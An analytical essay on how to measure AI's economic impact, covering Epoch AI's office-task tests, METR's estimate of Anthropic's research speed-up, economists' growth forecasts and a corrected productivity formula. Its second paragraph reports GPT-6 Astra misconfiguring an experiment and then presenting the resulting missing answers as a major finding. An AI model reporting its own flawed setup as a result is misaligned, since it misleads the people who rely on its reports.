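In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A manager would still have rejected or sent back the output for every task, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of the work.

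Checking a model's work takes skill. In one pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a major finding about the models' abilities. A reader who didn't examine the setup could easily have believed it.

Agents did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgment. Epoch AI removed one task from the test because agents had become good enough at it. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Hong and colleagues think economic effects could lag behind benchmark scores because an agent that meets most of a task's requirements still leaves a person to find and fix the mistakes, and the large saving comes only when it meets them all.

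If they are right, a steady rise in capability could produce sudden gains in particular tasks, and it would be hard to predict from a general index which tasks will improve next. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 percentage points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch AI's capability index.

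### The pace of research at Anthropic

Measures of activity have grown much faster than measures of results. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa infers from this only that researchers' output has more than doubled, because coding is just part of their job. In October, the average OpenAI researcher used agents for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, 11 times as much as before, but this figure doesn't measure the quality of the agents' work.

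Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate weights each task by the time a person would need, and "led" means that Claude completed most of the task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI notes that some of the ratings come from Claude itself. This share can't be compared directly with OpenAI's success rate, because a task can count as led by Claude even if people corrected Claude along the way.

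METR tried to measure the effect on progress itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR took no payment. Its main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the capability index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

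METR offers two possible reasons why including other companies' models lowers the rate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The result still surprised some close observers. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

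Anthropic redacted some material, but METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions and to say where they depended on what was redacted. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so even the full evidence might not settle the matter. There was also no comparison group of Anthropic researchers working without AI.

A bigger problem for predicting useful work is that the outcome METR measured is a benchmark index. A faster rise in the index shows that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models are improving more quickly, but Epoch AI's tests of office work suggest that the models' usefulness may not have improved at the same pace.

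### Why economists expect modest growth

Most economists expect AI to become far more capable without changing economic growth much. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 560 people between October 2025 and February 2026: 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy research, 38 forecasters with excellent records, and 401 ordinary Americans. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in typical medium-run forecasts by government agencies and private forecasters.

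The survey described several scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can complete coding tasks that would take a person five days, help run laboratories and manage complex business roles, and robots can do basic household tasks. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms everyone at many tasks and runs companies as well as a competent chief executive, while robots do nearly all industrial work. Economists on average gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance and the rapid one 14%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

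Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year. That would still make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than growth of 2.5% would. The economists were quite unsure, with 80% intervals from 1% to 7%. They expected the share of adults in the labor force to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of that fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI.

Their explanations mostly concern what happens after AI becomes capable:

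- Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and businesses will need time to reorganize around AI too.
- Work that still needs people will hold back the sectors that depend on it.
- Power plants, data centers and robot factories take years to build.
- An aging population, trade wars and political instability may offset part of the gain.

Respondents whose growth forecasts were in the top fifth answered that AI would bring scientific and technological breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) adds that AI, unlike electricity, could speed up its own adoption by handling paperwork such as compliance and regulatory approvals. It also argues that if AI can do research, the number of researchers will grow with the supply of chips rather than with the population.

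The argument from research has some support, but the evidence also shows a new bottleneck in checking results. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal versions of the proofs. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. More AI researchers will produce more ideas, but people or software will still have to check them, and drugs and machines take much longer to test than proofs.

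Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive. Agreeing on a trend for task length or compute would therefore leave most of their disagreement unresolved. For example, by autumn 2026 the best agents could reportedly finish software tasks that take a person about a week, so the coding part of the survey's moderate scenario for 2030 had arrived years early. But an economist who expects 3.5% growth even in the rapid scenario has little reason to raise a forecast much because of that.

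### Adoption makes more difference than model progress

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected forecasts in which AI adds anywhere from 0.07 to 30 percentage points to annual growth. The lowest comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, and Merali used the same formula to get a far higher figure:

gain in productivity = tasks AI can help with × share that firms automate × saving per task × labor's share of cost

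The formula requires the share of labor cost that AI saves, which can't exceed 100%. Merali instead enters the increase in output per worker, which is 175% halfway through the decade. With that increase, workers produce 2.75 times as much in the same time, which cuts the labor cost per unit by 64%. This error is corrected in the last column of the table.

| Over ten years | Acemoglu | Merali | Merali, corrected |
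|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can help with | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those that firms automate | 23% | 100% | 100% |
| Saving per task | 27% | 175% | 64% |
| Labor's share of cost | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Gain in productivity | 0.7% | 20% | 7% |

If models stopped improving at the level Merali tested, the corrected gain would be about 5% instead of 7%, so five years of model progress adds only about two percentage points. Using Acemoglu's assumption about adoption would reduce the gain from 7% to less than 2%. In this calculation, forecasting how many firms will use AI therefore matters more than forecasting how capable it will be. But the formula fixes the share of tasks that AI can help with at 20%, and faster progress might increase that share.

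Data on AI adoption are still limited. AI Frontiers, citing the US Census Bureau, reported in May 2026 that fewer than 10% of firms in most sectors had implemented AI. This figure doesn't measure how intensively firms use AI or how much time it saves them. The same article found no sign that wage gaps between occupations were narrowing or that patents per researcher were rising. US output and productivity growth were also near their usual levels in July 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

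These figures are consistent with slow adoption, but also with AI having become good enough only recently, since official statistics appear with a delay and many of the strongest agents came out after July. No national statistic yet shows the growth that the fastest forecasts predict. Those forecasts combine trends in capability or compute with assumptions about adoption that nobody has been able to test at scale.

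AI Frontiers suggests some ways to test them. If copywriters' wages fall while nurses' and teachers' wages do not, AI is probably replacing only work that is easy to check. If adoption spreads quickly in health care, where regulation and liability are strictest, institutions are less of an obstacle than many economists think. And if research output starts to rise with spending on compute rather than with the number of scientists, the case for much faster growth becomes considerably stronger.
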